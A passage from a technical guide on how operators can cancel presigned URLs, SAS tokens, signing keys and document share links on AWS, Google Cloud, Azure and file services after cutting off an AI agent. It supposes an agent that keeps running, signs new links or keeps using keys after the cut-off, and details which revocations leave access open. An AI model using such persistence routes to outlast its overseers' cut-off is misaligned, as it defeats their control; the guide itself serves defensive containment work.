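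This also affects other workloads because the condition checks only when a session began. Suppose three programs use the role "document-worker": a backup job whose session began at 12:50, the report agent at 13:20 and an invoicing service at 13:40. If the operator presses the button at 14:00, all three lose access. The operator could instead write the policy by hand with a limit of 13:30, so that the invoicing service keeps its access. No time limit can stop the agent without also stopping the backup job, because the backup job's session is older.

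Legitimate programs recover by getting new credentials, but some need help. For example, AWS's command-line tool stores credentials until they expire, and it keeps using ones that no longer work until someone deletes the stored copy. AWS warns that people working under the role can lose unsaved work. WithSecure found no easy way to list a role's active sessions and identify the bad one, so an administrator has to search the logs for its start time.

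Narrower methods work only if the programs labeled their sessions when they started them. A program can give a role session a name, and a policy can deny only sessions with that name. AWS points out that the name can change when one role assumes another. A second label, the source identity, can't change once set and carries over into later sessions. If every session of the report agent has the source identity "report-agent", the firm can deny that value without blocking the backup job or the invoicing service.

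Revoking sessions doesn't affect links signed with a permanent key, because the policy relies on a session's issue time, which a permanent key doesn't have. It also affects only old sessions, so an agent that is still running and allowed to assume the role can start a new session a minute later and sign new links. To prevent this, the operator has to remove the agent's permission to assume the role.

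Administrators can't revoke sessions of service-linked roles, which AWS services use for their own work. Roles from IAM Identity Center, AWS's central sign-in service for employees, have a separate revocation procedure.

### How quickly AWS applies a change

AWS doesn't promise how quickly any of these actions will take effect. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* explains that IAM is eventually consistent, so a change made in one data centre may take time to appear in another. The guide to disabling permissions says that policy updates might take "a few minutes". The revocation button allows for a shorter delay. Its policy also covers sessions that start up to about 30 seconds after the administrator presses it, to catch an agent that renews its credentials while the policy is still spreading.

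Published measurements are scarce. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* mentions Eduard Agavriloae's finding that deleted AWS access keys could still create new credentials for four seconds. Few clients would click a link in that time, but a program could easily send a request. The danger is that the new credentials might outlast the key that created them. The figure is for deleted keys, so it doesn't measure how long a changed policy takes to stop a presigned URL. WithSecure's tests don't measure this either, because they tracked access in hours and didn't time the refusal after the user's deletion.

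An operator can measure the delay by signing a URL to a harmless file with the agent's credentials before the cut-off, then requesting the file several times a second afterwards. Leon used a similar method on Google's keys, with three to five requests a second, and saw successes and refusals mixed together as the change reached different servers at different times. Because a single refusal may be followed by a success, the operator should wait for several minutes without a success before recording when access ended.

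### CloudFront and Cloudflare R2

AWS also offers signed URLs through CloudFront, its content delivery network. They look similar to S3's but depend on a different key. The operator creates a key pair, registers the public key with CloudFront and gives the private key to the program that signs the links. CloudFront checks the signature and expiry, but does not check whether an IAM user or role still has permission to read the file.

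Deleting the agent's IAM user therefore has no effect on CloudFront links, which can also last longer than seven days. The operator can end them early by removing the public key from the keys CloudFront trusts. Every link signed with the matching private key then stops working. This step is essential if the agent had a copy of the private key, because anyone with that copy could otherwise keep signing new links.

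R2, Cloudflare's storage service, copies S3's design more closely. Cloudflare's *Presigned URLs* describes links that use Signature Version 4, last from one second to seven days, and allow one operation on one file. A program signs them without contacting R2, using a key from an R2 API token, the service's equivalent of an access key. Cloudflare says anyone with the link can use it until it expires, but doesn't say what happens if someone revokes the token first. R2 has to check the signature against the token's secret, so the link should fail, but an operator who depends on this should test it.

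Cloudflare is clearer about R2's temporary credentials, which a program can derive from a token and limit to a single bucket. According to Cloudflare's *Temporary credentials*, revoking the parent token immediately stops all credentials derived from it, as a revocation did in System R. In WithSecure's third test on AWS, by contrast, deleting the user left the role session working for an hour. R2 may be able to do this because a temporary credential created locally reuses the parent's key ID, so each request shows which token it came from. The operator of an R2 agent only has to revoke the parent token, but this also cuts off every legitimate program that relies on it.

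## How does the signing key change the life of a Google Cloud signed URL?

A Google Cloud signed URL lasts at most seven days, the same limit as on S3. The signing key determines whether the URL lasts its full stated time and how an operator can end it sooner. A program can sign with a downloaded private key, ask Google to sign with a key Google holds, or use an HMAC key, a shared secret like the one that signs S3 links.

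Every signed URL names an account, usually a service account, which is for a program rather than a person. Google Cloud requires that account to have permission for any request made with the URL. The account is the signer and the agent is the issuer, whichever key the agent uses.

| Key | Who holds the secret | Signer | Longest life to rely on | What to remove to end the link early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
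| Downloaded private key | The agent or its tool server | The service account that owns the key | 7 days | The key, or the signer's access to the file |
| Google-held key, used through signBlob | Google | The service account that the agent names | 12 hours | The signer's access to the file |
| HMAC key | The agent or its tool server | The service account or user that owns the key | 7 days | The key, or the signer's access to the file |

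### Downloaded private keys

A service account can have up to ten of these keys. Google Cloud stores only the public half of each, and the keys never expire by default. A program uses the private half to sign URLs on its own machine, as on S3.

Google accepts a signed URL only until it expires or the key that signed it is gone, so deleting a key ends every link it signed. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* entry for service-account keys also lists commands to disable and re-enable a key, and re-enabling it would presumably make unexpired links work again. One account can have several keys, so a firm can give each agent its own and delete one without breaking the other agents' links.

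An administrator can also set an expiry time, such as 24 hours, for new keys but not existing ones. By the earliest-failure rule, a seven-day link signed with such a key should stop working when the key expires. Google advises against expiring keys in production because they can cause outages.

Aikido, a security company, found that deleting a service-account key took effect in about five seconds. Signed URLs may keep working for longer. Google recommends that services which keep copies of the public keys refresh them every 15 minutes, so such a service could accept a deleted key for up to 15 minutes. An operator concerned about the delay can measure it with a link to a harmless file, as on S3.

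The drawback of a downloaded key is that a thief can act as the service account until the operator notices and deletes the key.

### Asking Google to sign

An agent can avoid holding a key by calling signBlob, a Google service that signs whatever text it receives. According to Google Cloud's *Method* reference for signBlob, and its guides to signed URLs, the process works like this:

1. The agent writes out the future request and turns it into a string to sign, much as it would for S3.
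2. It sends the string to signBlob with the name of a service account.
3. Google checks that the agent has a permission called iam.serviceAccounts.signBlob on that account.
4. Google signs the string with a private key that never leaves its systems, and returns the signature and the key's ID.
5. The agent adds the signature to the URL.

Suppose the consultancy's agent runs as report-agent and signs as a service account called link-signer. The agent needs the right to sign, and link-signer needs the right to read the report. Google Cloud's *V4 signing process with Cloud Storage tools* lists these as separate requirements. According to Brainstacks' *Why GCS Signed URLs Become Complex with Workload Identity*, an engineer's blog post, Google checks the agent's right to sign when the agent signs the link, and link-signer's permissions when someone opens it.

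Removing report-agent's right to sign therefore shouldn't affect links it has already made. The URL names link-signer and contains nothing about report-agent, so the storage service can't check whether report-agent still has that right. Google's signBlob reference doesn't cover this case.

| Act | Links already made | New links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing report-agent's access to the bucket | Keep working | The agent can still make them |
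| Removing report-agent's right to sign as link-signer | Keep working | The agent can't make them |
| Deleting link-signer's downloaded keys | Keep working | The agent can still make them |
| Removing link-signer's access to the bucket | Stop | The agent can sign them, but they fail |
| Disabling link-signer | Should stop | Should stop |

In the first row, an operator takes away the agent's access to "Clients", but the agent can still get the files, which the operator may not expect. report-agent never needed storage access to sign, so it can make a new link as link-signer and open the file itself.

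An operator could delete every downloaded key and leave all the signBlob links working, because signBlob uses a separate key pair that Google manages for each service account. Customers can delete only the keys they created.

The best evidence that removing link-signer's bucket access works comes from a related credential. In *The Unauditable, Unmanageable HMAC Keys in Google Cloud*, Traxler (2024) examined requests that carried a signature in a header instead of in the URL. These requests stopped working when an administrator removed the user's storage roles or suspended the user, and worked again if the administrator reversed the change before the requests expired. This fits Brainstacks' account, in which access is checked at the time of use. Traxler worked with user accounts, so an operator who plans to disable a service account should first check that doing so stops a test link. Disabling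 link-signer would also stop every other program that runs under it.

Changing link-signer's role can be more precise than removing its access. Google's Storage Object User role allows downloads, uploads and overwriting, while Storage Object Viewer is enough for downloads. Replacing Storage Object User with Storage Object Viewer should stop link-signer's upload links from working without affecting clients' downloads. A third role, Storage Object Creator, allows uploads but not overwriting. If link-signer has only that role, the holder of an upload link can't replace a finished report, unlike the holder of an S3 upload link.

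If two agents both sign as link-signer, none of these changes affects one agent's links without affecting the other's. A firm that expects to cut off agents individually needs a separate signing account for each.

Some agents run on a Google machine as the signing account, link-signer. The administrator then gives link-signer the right to sign for itself, and disabling that account should stop both the agent and its links. An agent can also sign through a chain of service accounts, because signBlob accepts a chain in which each account has the right to act as the next. The URL identifies only the last account, which may be several steps away from the agent.

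### Why a signBlob link can fail early

signBlob can't guarantee the seven-day link that the consultancy promised its client. Google Cloud's *Create signatures*, updated in September 2025, warns that a signBlob signature is usable for at least 12 hours but might stop working before its stated expiry, because Google regularly replaces the keys. Once Google withdraws the public key, nobody can verify the signature.

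According to Google Cloud's *gcloud storage sign-url*, updated in May 2026, Google's command-line tool allows at most 12 hours for a link signed with a Google-held key and seven days for one signed with a downloaded key. The tool itself sets the 12-hour limit, so a program that calls signBlob directly can still write a seven-day expiry into the URL, but the link may stop working within the first day.

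Many such links last longer than 12 hours, which is only the guaranteed minimum. One version of Google's API documentation gives a two-week limit on how long a Google-held key is used for signing, but the current version omits this figure. If a key signs from day 0 to day 14, a seven-day link made on day 1 lasts its full term, but one made in the key's final hour could fail 12 hours later. Google also phases keys in and out gradually, so two links made a minute apart may depend on different keys and fail on different days.

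A developer's complaint from 2021 fits this pattern. In *generate_signed_url allows create of urls with expiration greater than 7 days*, issue 456 in Google's Python storage library, sww314 described links with a requested lifetime of 45 days that customers opened from exported spreadsheets. The links used to work for more than a week, but now failed after a week with the error "SignatureDoesNotMatch". The developer suspected that Google had replaced the signing key.

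That explanation is plausible, since the error concerns the signature rather than the expiry. But sww314's steps for reproducing the fault were to wait more than seven days and then try the link, so they don't show when it stopped working. The link also used V2, an older signing method for which the library accepted a 45-day lifetime. The report is good evidence that a signBlob link can fail long before its stated expiry, though only weak evidence that it will last a week.

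Key replacement is little help to an operator who wants to end a link early, because a signature lasts at least twelve hours and whether it fails early after that is a matter of chance. The operator can record the key ID that signBlob returns with each signature. Google publishes the current public keys for every service account, so if that ID is no longer on the list, the link should no longer work.

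### The outage of August 2015

Keys can also break links that nobody meant to cancel. On 26 August 2015, signed URLs failed for about 18% of the projects using them. Most of the errors occurred over roughly three hours, but a few projects had trouble for about 13 hours. Other requests worked normally.

Google Cloud (2015) traced the fault to an earlier configuration change. At the time, customers signed with their own private keys. The change mistakenly applied Google's automatic key management for internal accounts to some customers' service accounts, which gave them extra, short-lived key pairs. Google reversed the change but left the extra keys in place.

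When those keys expired, the program that verified signatures treated their presence as an error and rejected every signed URL for the account, even though the customers' own keys and links were still valid. Engineers had to remove the expired keys by hand, but they couldn't get access to the secured system that held the keys until 10:34, about three hours after the first errors.

Google said it would make the verifier handle expired keys better, so the same fault is unlikely to recur. During the outage, the links returned 500 and 503 errors, which indicate a server fault. A link that fails this way may work again an hour later, so an operator testing whether a cut-off worked should wait for an error that refuses the request, such as the signature mismatch in sww314's report.

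### HMAC keys

Google offers HMAC keys mainly so programs written for other storage services, such as S3, can work with Google's storage. The agent holds the secret and signs locally, as it would with an AWS access key. Google Cloud's *Manage HMAC keys for service accounts* describes how an administrator can list a project's keys, see each key's state and account, and disable or delete them. According to the code of Google's Python library, an inactive key cannot be used to sign requests, so disabling a key should stop its links from working until someone reactivates the key.

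Google Cloud keeps a service account's HMAC keys separate from its ordinary keys. Deleting all of link-signer's downloaded private keys leaves its HMAC keys in place, so an operator has to check both lists.

Keys that belong to a person's account are much harder to control. In 2024, Traxler found that administrators couldn't list or delete another user's HMAC keys or prevent their creation, and that Google's audit logs didn't record when keys were created. Google closed her report as intended behaviour. Users create these keys through the web console while logged in, so an agent operating an employee's browser could create one too.

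Changing the employee's password doesn't stop requests signed with such a key, and suspending the employee stops them only while the suspension lasts. If the employee still works at the firm, the simplest remedy is for them to delete the key in the console.

### Upload sessions

A signed URL can also start an upload session that outlasts it. Google recommends resumable uploads for large files, so that a broken connection doesn't force the sender to start again. The first request opens the session, and Cloud Storage returns a new address for the data. This address expires after a week, and Google Cloud describes it as an authentication token that anyone can use to upload the data without a signature or an account.

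Suppose the agent signs a ten-minute upload link at 09:00 on Monday, and a client uses it at 09:05 to open a session. The link expires at 09:10, but the session address works until 09:05 the following Monday. An operator who reads "ten minutes" in the agent's settings would underestimate how long the client has access by almost a week.

Agents also open sessions without a signed URL. Google's Python library does so automatically for files larger than 8 MiB, and the command-line tool's copy command also uses sessions. The session's address normally stays inside the program, but it becomes a bearer capability for others if the agent shares it or logs it where they can read it.

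A holder can do less harm with a session than with most upload links, because a session covers one file name and the holder can't change data that Cloud Storage has already saved. But an unfinished upload doesn't appear in the bucket, and a finished one replaces any file with the same name. An operator could inspect "Clients" after the cut-off and find nothing wrong, and a holder could still replace report.pdf five days later.

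To cancel a session, the operator sends a DELETE request to the session address, so a tool that opens sessions for other people should store each address. Removing bucket permissions is less dependable. According to Google Cloud's *Perform resumable uploads*, an interrupted upload may fail to resume because permissions have changed, but only "under rare circumstances". If the addresses are lost, the operator should treat the bucket as open to late uploads for a week after the agent's last session began, and keep copies of any files that matter.

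### Firebase download tokens

Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, stores files in Cloud Storage but uses its own download links. Each link contains a random token that Firebase stores with the file's metadata. No key signs the link and it has no expiry by default, so it behaves like a share link. Deleting the agent's keys or disabling its account does not remove the token. To end access, the operator revokes the token in the Firebase console or deletes the file.

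## Which Azure shared access signatures can be cancelled, and how?

An operator can cancel any Azure shared access signature (SAS) before it expires, but usually has to cancel other links along with it. Programs sign two of the three types, account SASs and service SASs, with the storage account's key, so these links keep working after the operator disables the agent. They sign the third type, user delegation SASs, with a key obtained through an identity, such as the agent's own. These links depend on that identity's permissions and last at most seven days, but disabling the identity may not stop them.

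### The three types and their keys

Azure keeps files, which it calls blobs, in containers, much as S3 keeps objects in buckets. Containers sit inside a storage account, which is a place for data rather than a user's login, and which can also hold message queues, tables and file shares. Each storage account has two keys, key1 and key2, and Microsoft warns that anyone with either key effectively has access to all the account's data.

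People and programs sign in through Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. An administrator grants permissions to an Entra identity by assigning it roles, such as one for reading blobs. The table lists the definitions from Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* and the limits on how long each type of signature can last.

| Type | Signing key | What a link can cover | Longest life |
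| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account SAS | Storage account key | One or more storage services, including creating and deleting containers | No fixed limit |
| Service SAS | Storage account key | Data in one service, such as a single blob or container | No fixed limit |
| User delegation SAS | User delegation key, obtained through an Entra identity | Data that the identity itself can reach | 7 days |

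### How to recognise each type

An operator who finds a link can tell its type from the fields after the question mark. Microsoft's documentation has an example of each of the three types, and each example is valid for eight hours.

| Field | Account SAS | Service SAS | User delegation SAS | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ss | b | | | Services covered, here blobs |
| srt | sco | | | Levels covered: service, container and object |
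| sr | | b | b | Resource covered, here one blob |
| sp | rwlc | rw | rw | Permissions: read, write, list, create |
| st | 2023-05-24T01:51:36Z | 2023-05-24T01:13:55Z | 2023-05-24T01:13:55Z | Start |
| se | 2023-05-24T09:51:36Z | 2023-05-24T09:13:55Z | 2023-05-24T09:13:55Z | Expiry |
| sip | | 168.1.5.60-168.1.5.70 | An address range | Network addresses allowed to use the link |
| spr | https | https | https | Encrypted connections only |
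| sv | 2022-11-02 | 2022-11-02 | 2022-11-02 | Version of the storage service |
| skoid | | | An object ID | The identity that requested the key |
| sktid | | | A tenant ID | The organisation's Entra directory |
| skt, ske | | | 01:13:55Z and 09:13:55Z, same day | Start and expiry of the key |
| sks, skv | | | b, 2022-11-02 | Service and version for the key |
| sig | A signature | A signature | A signature | HMAC over the other details |

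The skoid field appears only in a user delegation SAS, and the ss field only in an account SAS. A link with neither is a service SAS. If it has an si field, it refers to a stored access policy, and the operator can cancel the link through that policy.

The skoid value identifies the signer, which may not be the agent. If a tool server requests the key and signs on the agent's behalf, it identifies the server. The two types signed with an account key do not identify who created them.

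### Why account-key links outlive the agent

WithSecure sent a request with a deliberately wrong signature, and the error message showed the text that the signature on an account-key link covers: the permission, the times, the path to the blob, the protocol, the version and the resource type. None of these depends on the agent's identity, so disabling or deleting that identity does not affect the link.

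An agent that signs such links itself must have the account key, according to Microsoft's *Create an account SAS*. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the cloud security company Wiz's account of a leak, reports that even a person who creates a link in the Azure web portal uses the key without noticing, because the browser downloads it and signs the link locally. If a copy of the agent is still running with the key in memory, it can sign new links after the cut-off or use the key to read the files directly. The operator then has to replace the key even if every existing link is harmless. If a separate server signed the links and the agent never had the key, the operator can consider letting the links expire.

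An ad hoc SAS sets its own validity period and permissions and doesn't refer to a stored policy. According to Microsoft's *Create a service SAS*, regenerating the account key is the only way to revoke one immediately. This also revokes every other account SAS and service SAS signed with that key, and locks out programs that use the key until someone updates them.

The second key allows an orderly replacement. Suppose the consultancy's invoicing program and its link server both use key1. The firm can switch both to key2, send clients new links signed with key2, and only then regenerate key1. The old links work until then, which is acceptable if a project has ended. But if the agent was sending files to the wrong people, the firm should regenerate key1 first and repair the invoicing program afterwards.

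The link has no field that identifies which of the two keys signed it. Azure's request logs can show the signing key once somebody uses the link, but an operator without those logs may have to regenerate both keys.

An administrator can also disable Shared Key authorisation, which is access based on account keys, for a storage account. Microsoft says clients must then use Entra ID or a user delegation SAS, so the setting should stop every account SAS and service SAS at once. It also blocks programs that use the keys directly. Because the keys haven't changed, unexpired links will probably work again if the administrator reverses the setting.

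Files.com, a file-transfer company, connects to its customers' Azure storage with a SAS. Its documentation page *access key vs. shared access signature sas token* advises customers to sign long-term tokens with the account key, because a token tied to an employee breaks the connection when that employee leaves. This is sensible for a connection meant to last for years, but a poor choice for an agent's links to clients, which the firm may need to cancel without affecting anything else.

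### Stored access policies

A stored access policy on a container lets an operator cancel a service SAS without regenerating the key. The start time, expiry and permissions can each be set in the link or in the policy, but not in both. Azure looks up the policy on every request, so changing it changes all the links that refer to it.

This allows finer control than cancellation. If the consultancy's client could read and replace files during a project, the firm can remove the write permission when the project ends and leave the reports readable. It can also move the deadline back a month. The client keeps the same link in both cases.

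Only a service SAS supports these policies, and a container, queue, table or file share can have no more than five at a time. Microsoft's *Define a stored access policy* says that trying to set a sixth returns an error. The consultancy could give each of five clients a separate policy and cancel one client's links without affecting the others, but a sixth client would need another container. One policy per agent would use fewer policies, but the consultancy would then have to cancel all of an agent's links together. It has to choose before it issues the links, because it can't attach a policy to an existing link.

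The operator revokes the links by deleting the policy, renaming it or setting its expiry in the past. Microsoft says this works immediately, but also warns that a new or updated policy may take up to 30 seconds to take effect.

If someone later creates a policy with the deleted policy's name, unexpired links that refer to that name become valid again, with the new policy's permissions. New policies should therefore always have new names. Azure replaces a container's whole list of policies in one command, so a setup script that submits an old list could also accidentally restore a policy that the operator had deleted.

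### Links signed with a delegation key

For a user delegation SAS, the agent doesn't need the storage account's key. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* gives the steps:

1. An administrator assigns the agent's identity a role that lets it request delegation keys, along with roles for the files it will share.
2. The agent signs in through Entra ID and receives an access token.
3. It uses the token to request a user delegation key, which can be valid for up to seven days.
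4. It signs links with that key, as many as it likes, until the key expires.

A link stops working when the key that signed it expires, even if the link's own expiry is later. If the agent obtains a seven-day key at 09:00 on Monday and signs a link on Friday, the link fails at 09:00 the following Monday. To keep the consultancy's promise of seven days, the agent should request a new key for each link. Azure can then provide seven-day links without a permanent key. S3's temporary credentials don't last that long, and Google guarantees signBlob signatures for only 12 hours.

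The delegation key doesn't depend on the access token used to obtain it, so revoking the token doesn't stop a running agent from signing more links with a key it already has.

Azure checks the signer's roles each time someone opens a link. If *S* is the set of actions that the signer's roles allow on the file and *L* is the set that the link allows, the holder can perform only the actions in

*S* ∩ *L*.

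If the agent can read and write the report but the link allows only reading, the client can only read the report. If the firm removes all the agent's roles, *S* is empty and the link no longer works.

Microsoft documents two ways to revoke these links. The first, which it calls the quickest, is to revoke the delegation keys. The command applies to a whole storage account. In Microsoft's sample code, it takes the account's name and resource group, with no way to specify a single key or signer. Cloud Guru's training exercise *Create a User Delegation SAS using Azure CLI* also describes the command as revoking all the account's delegation keys. If three agents share files from one storage account, revoking one agent's links this way also revokes the other agents' links.

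Other programs can recover by requesting new keys and sending out new links. The agent being cut off can do the same if it still has its role and a valid access token, so the operator should remove the role before revoking the keys.

The second way is to change or remove the signer's role assignments. Links signed by other identities keep working, but the signer also loses its own access to the files. Role assignments can apply to a container, a storage account or a larger group of resources, so the operator has to check for any that remain at a higher level. WithSecure found that restoring the roles also restores the links, so a firm that wants to give the agent its roles back within a week should revoke the delegation keys first.

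Microsoft warns that existing links may keep working for a while after an operator uses either method, because Azure Storage caches both delegation keys and role assignments. Microsoft doesn't say how long the delay can last. As on S3, an operator can measure it with a link to a harmless file.

Regenerating the storage account's keys doesn't affect user delegation SASs, according to Microsoft's *Manage life cycle for storage account access keys*. An operator who responds to an incident only by replacing both keys may leave some links working for up to a week.

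### Whether disabling the account is enough

A Microsoft training page instead tells administrators to revoke the Entra credentials used to create the delegation key. Microsoft's other documentation doesn't support the view that disabling the agent's account is enough, though an operator could read the training page that way.

The guide to user delegation SASs lists only the two methods above. It says Azure Storage checks whether the signer has the required permissions, but doesn't mention checking whether the signer's account is enabled. Microsoft's emergency procedure for Entra users, reproduced in *Users Revoke Access* (2026), blocks new sign-ins and revokes refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens. Neither step removes a role or revokes a delegation key.

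Disabled accounts also appear to keep their roles. Tenable's *Ensure disabled user accounts do not have read, write, or owner permissions*, part of a security benchmark, tells administrators to find disabled accounts and remove such roles, which would be unnecessary if disabling an account removed them automatically.

In contrast, Files.com's documentation says that a user delegation signature stops working if its user "is later off-boarded from Azure". But offboarding can include removing roles or deleting the account, and Files.com doesn't say which step ends the access.

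Disabling the account alone is therefore not a documented way to cancel these links, which probably keep working until they expire. Neither Microsoft nor Files.com reports a test that would confirm this. An operator should still disable the account to stop the agent from signing in again to get new keys, but should also remove its roles and revoke the delegation keys.

The table shows the effect of each action on links that an agent signed itself.

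| Act | Account SAS or ad hoc service SAS | Service SAS with a stored policy | User delegation SAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disabling the agent's identity | Keeps working | Keeps working | Probably keeps working until it expires |
| Removing the agent's roles | Keeps working | Keeps working | Stops, perhaps after a delay |
| Revoking the delegation keys | Keeps working | Keeps working | Stops, perhaps after a delay |
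| Deleting the stored policy | Keeps working | Stops | Keeps working |
| Regenerating the account key that signed it | Stops | Stops | Keeps working |

### Deleted files and reused names

Deleting a file stops all three types of link to it from working, but they can start working again if a new file has the same name. WithSecure deleted containers and blobs, created new ones with the same names, and found that unexpired links to the old ones opened the new ones. This happened with every type of SAS because, as on S3, the signature covers only the name.

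If the consultancy deletes a client's report.pdf because its link has leaked, and a replacement agent saves the corrected version under the same name the next day, anyone with the leaked link can read the corrected version. Using a new file name prevents this if the link covers a single file, but a link to the whole container will open any file in it.

WithSecure describes how an attacker could exploit this on a site that names each customer's container after the customer. The attacker registers under several common names, saves the links, cancels the registrations and waits for real customers to register under those names. WithSecure suggested that Azure sign a unique identifier for each container instead of its name. Microsoft's security team closed the report because the issue did not meet its threshold for a fix, but passed the information to other teams.

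In WithSecure's tests, deleting the whole storage account and recreating it under the same name stopped the links from working. The new account had new keys, so the old signatures no longer matched.

### The 38 TB exposure

Microsoft AI researchers published an account SAS that exposed private files for almost three years. On 20 July 2020, they put it in a public GitHub repository, robust-models-transfer, so that others could download image-recognition models, but the link covered the entire storage account.

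Wiz found the link during a search for exposed cloud storage. Besides the models, the account held 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. The account would have looked private to anyone checking its settings, because Azure doesn't list the SASs issued for it.

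The link also gave full control instead of read-only access, so a holder could delete or replace files. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded. According to Wiz, an attacker could have put malicious code into the models and infected people who downloaded them from Microsoft's repository. Wiz doesn't report that anyone did this.

The first link was set to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October, the researchers changed the expiry in the repository to 6 October 2051. Since the signature covers the expiry, someone must have signed a new link, which would have been a good opportunity to limit the new link to the models. The original link lasted about 15 months, which is long by Microsoft's present standards, but its expiry would have ended the exposure in 2021 if nobody had renewed the access with the same scope.

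Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft invalidated it two days later. The repository didn't get a replacement link until 7 July, so the public download presumably failed for 13 days. Microsoft finished its internal investigation on 16 August, and both companies published their accounts of the incident on 18 September.

Wiz blamed the design of SASs as well as the researchers' mistake. Programs create account SASs without contacting Azure, so an administrator has no list of them and can't tell how many are in use. Account SASs have no maximum lifetime, and nobody can revoke one without invalidating everything else signed with the same key. Monitoring their use requires turning on and paying for logs for each storage account. Wiz concluded that companies should consider an account SAS as sensitive as the key itself and avoid using one to share files with outsiders.

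Microsoft (2023) replied that neither Azure Storage nor the SAS feature had a vulnerability and that no customer data had been exposed. It said that an operator can revoke a SAS at any time by rotating its parent key, and that SASs also support "fine-grained revocation at the container level", which refers to stored access policies.

Both companies describe the mechanism correctly, but Microsoft's reply understates the drawbacks of revocation. The leaked link was an account SAS, which doesn't support stored access policies, so the finer method wasn't available. Microsoft's own catalogue of attack techniques is closer to Wiz's view. Its entry *Create SAS token* warns that attackers can use long-lived SASs to keep their access, and says that storage accounts don't monitor the tokens. It also says that only a service SAS can be revoked, which overstates the problem, because regenerating the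 key ends an account SAS and user delegation SASs have their own revocation command.

Microsoft also disclosed that its scanner had found this link in the repository, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft fixed the cause and widened GitHub's scanning to flag any SAS with an excessive lifetime or permissions. The scanning covers public code, so it won't find a link that an agent has emailed to a client.

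Microsoft also advised limiting each SAS to the files and permissions the client needs, planning how to revoke it, and keeping its lifetime to an hour or less. Versions of Azure Storage before 2012 enforced that one-hour limit on ad hoc links. The consultancy's client opens the report a day after receiving it, when a one-hour link would have expired, so the firm would need a way for clients to request new links.

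### What has changed since 2023

The largest change is that fewer programs now need an account key to share data. User delegation SASs used to work only for blobs and Azure's related Data Lake storage. In January, ellievail (2026) announced on Microsoft's storage blog, in *User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues*, that they were now generally available for those three services too. Some of Microsoft's documentation still describes the older restriction. In February, Microsoft also began a public preview of links that work only for a named Entra identity.

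Microsoft now recommends disallowing Shared Key authorisation. In a storage account with that setting, an agent can't create a working link that lasts until 2051, because every SAS that still works is limited to seven days.

For storage accounts that still use keys, an administrator can set an upper limit on how long a SAS should last. Microsoft was recommending such expiration policies in 2023. Azure's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* says a policy covers all three types and can "recommend or enforce" the limit, but the effects it describes are a warning to the person creating the link and a log entry when someone uses it. A warning is unlikely to reach an agent that signs links in its own code. An operator who relies on the limit should check that Azure refuses links that exceed it.

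Before setting the limit on some older storage accounts, the administrator must rotate both keys, which cancels every link signed with them. Azure File Sync, which copies files between Azure and a company's own servers, stops syncing if the limit is shorter than three days.

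## Do document share links survive the agent that made them?

Document share links usually outlive the agent that made them. Google Drive, OneDrive, Dropbox and Box store the permission behind a link with the document, so revoking the agent's tokens doesn't affect the link. Suspending or deleting an account matters mainly when that account owns the document. Box blocks a suspended owner's files by default, while the other three generally leave them shared. Deleting the owner's account often ends the link, but only because the service removes the document too.

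### What the link points to

Google describes a Drive permission as a record that gives "a user, group, domain, or the world" access to a file or folder. Suppose the consultancy's agent shares report.pdf with anyone who has the link. It adds a permission for the world to the file and emails the client the file's address. When the client opens that address, Drive checks the permission and shows the file. An operator can end the access by deleting the permission.

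Microsoft offers three main kinds of link to files in OneDrive, which holds each user's own files, and SharePoint, which holds those of teams.

| Link | Who can open it | Can a recipient pass it on? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone | Whoever has the link, without signing in | Yes |
| People in your organization | Any member of the organisation who has the link and signs in | Yes, but only to other members |
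| Specific people | The people the sender named, after signing in | No |

Only an Anyone link is a full bearer capability. Microsoft calls it "a transferable, revocable secret key" and says nobody can audit the access of people who use it. Employees can forward an organisation link to each other, but an outsider who finds it can't get past the sign-in page.

Once an agent can no longer sign in, it can't use an organisation link it kept, but a copy of the agent that is still running can open an Anyone link.

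Box has similar link types. Opening a link for "people with the link" requires no Box account, according to a reply in Box's support forum, *Unable to access shared file*, though the link's creator can add a password or an expiry date. Google lets a program set an expiry date only on permissions for users and groups, and at most a year ahead. A Drive link open to anyone therefore has no expiry date, and lasts until somebody removes the permission or the file becomes unavailable.

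### Who owns the document

Microsoft distinguishes three ways an agent can access documents: on behalf of a user, as an application, or with its own user identity.

With delegated access, the agent uses an employee's token and acts as that employee, who owns the report. Revoking the token stops the agent from making more links, but the existing link stays until the employee removes it or something happens to the employee's account. That may be years later, when the employee leaves and nobody remembers that an agent shared the report.

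Google's application accounts, called service accounts, have no storage and can't own files, according to Google. They must upload to a shared drive, which belongs to the organisation, or act for a human user. Deleting the service account therefore leaves the report and its link in place. Older accounts may be an exception. In *Google drive, service account changes and rclone*, a forum user interpreted an email from Google to mean that the restriction applies only to service accounts created after 15 April 2025. An operator should check whether an older account owns any files before deleting it.

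On Microsoft 365, an application can work in a SharePoint site or someone's OneDrive, and deleting the application shouldn't remove files from either. On Box, however, an application's service account can hold content. Box suggests moving a departing employee's files there, so a service account that appears to belong to the agent may contain other people's work.

The third arrangement gives the agent its own storage. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* describes "agentic users", which are agent accounts that can have a mailbox and a OneDrive if the firm buys the licences. The agent then owns the files it writes, as an employee would.

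| | Employee's delegated access | Application account | Agent's own user account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of the report | The employee | Usually the organisation or an employee | The agent |
| Link after token revocation | Works | Works | Works |
| Link after suspension of the agent's account | Works, since there is no such account | Works, unless the account owns the file and the service blocks it | Generally works, but not on Box by default |
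| Link after deletion of the agent's account | Works, since there is no such account | Works, unless the account owns the file | Depends on the service and on whether anyone transfers the file |

### Google Drive

Google's *Suspend a user temporarily* says that suspending a user does not delete their documents, and that collaborators can still view and edit the files they had access to. That access has no time limit. In 2025, Case Western Reserve University's *Google Files Shared By Suspended Users* told staff that such files stayed available to active users until the university removed them. The university planned to do this for people who had left more than six months earlier.

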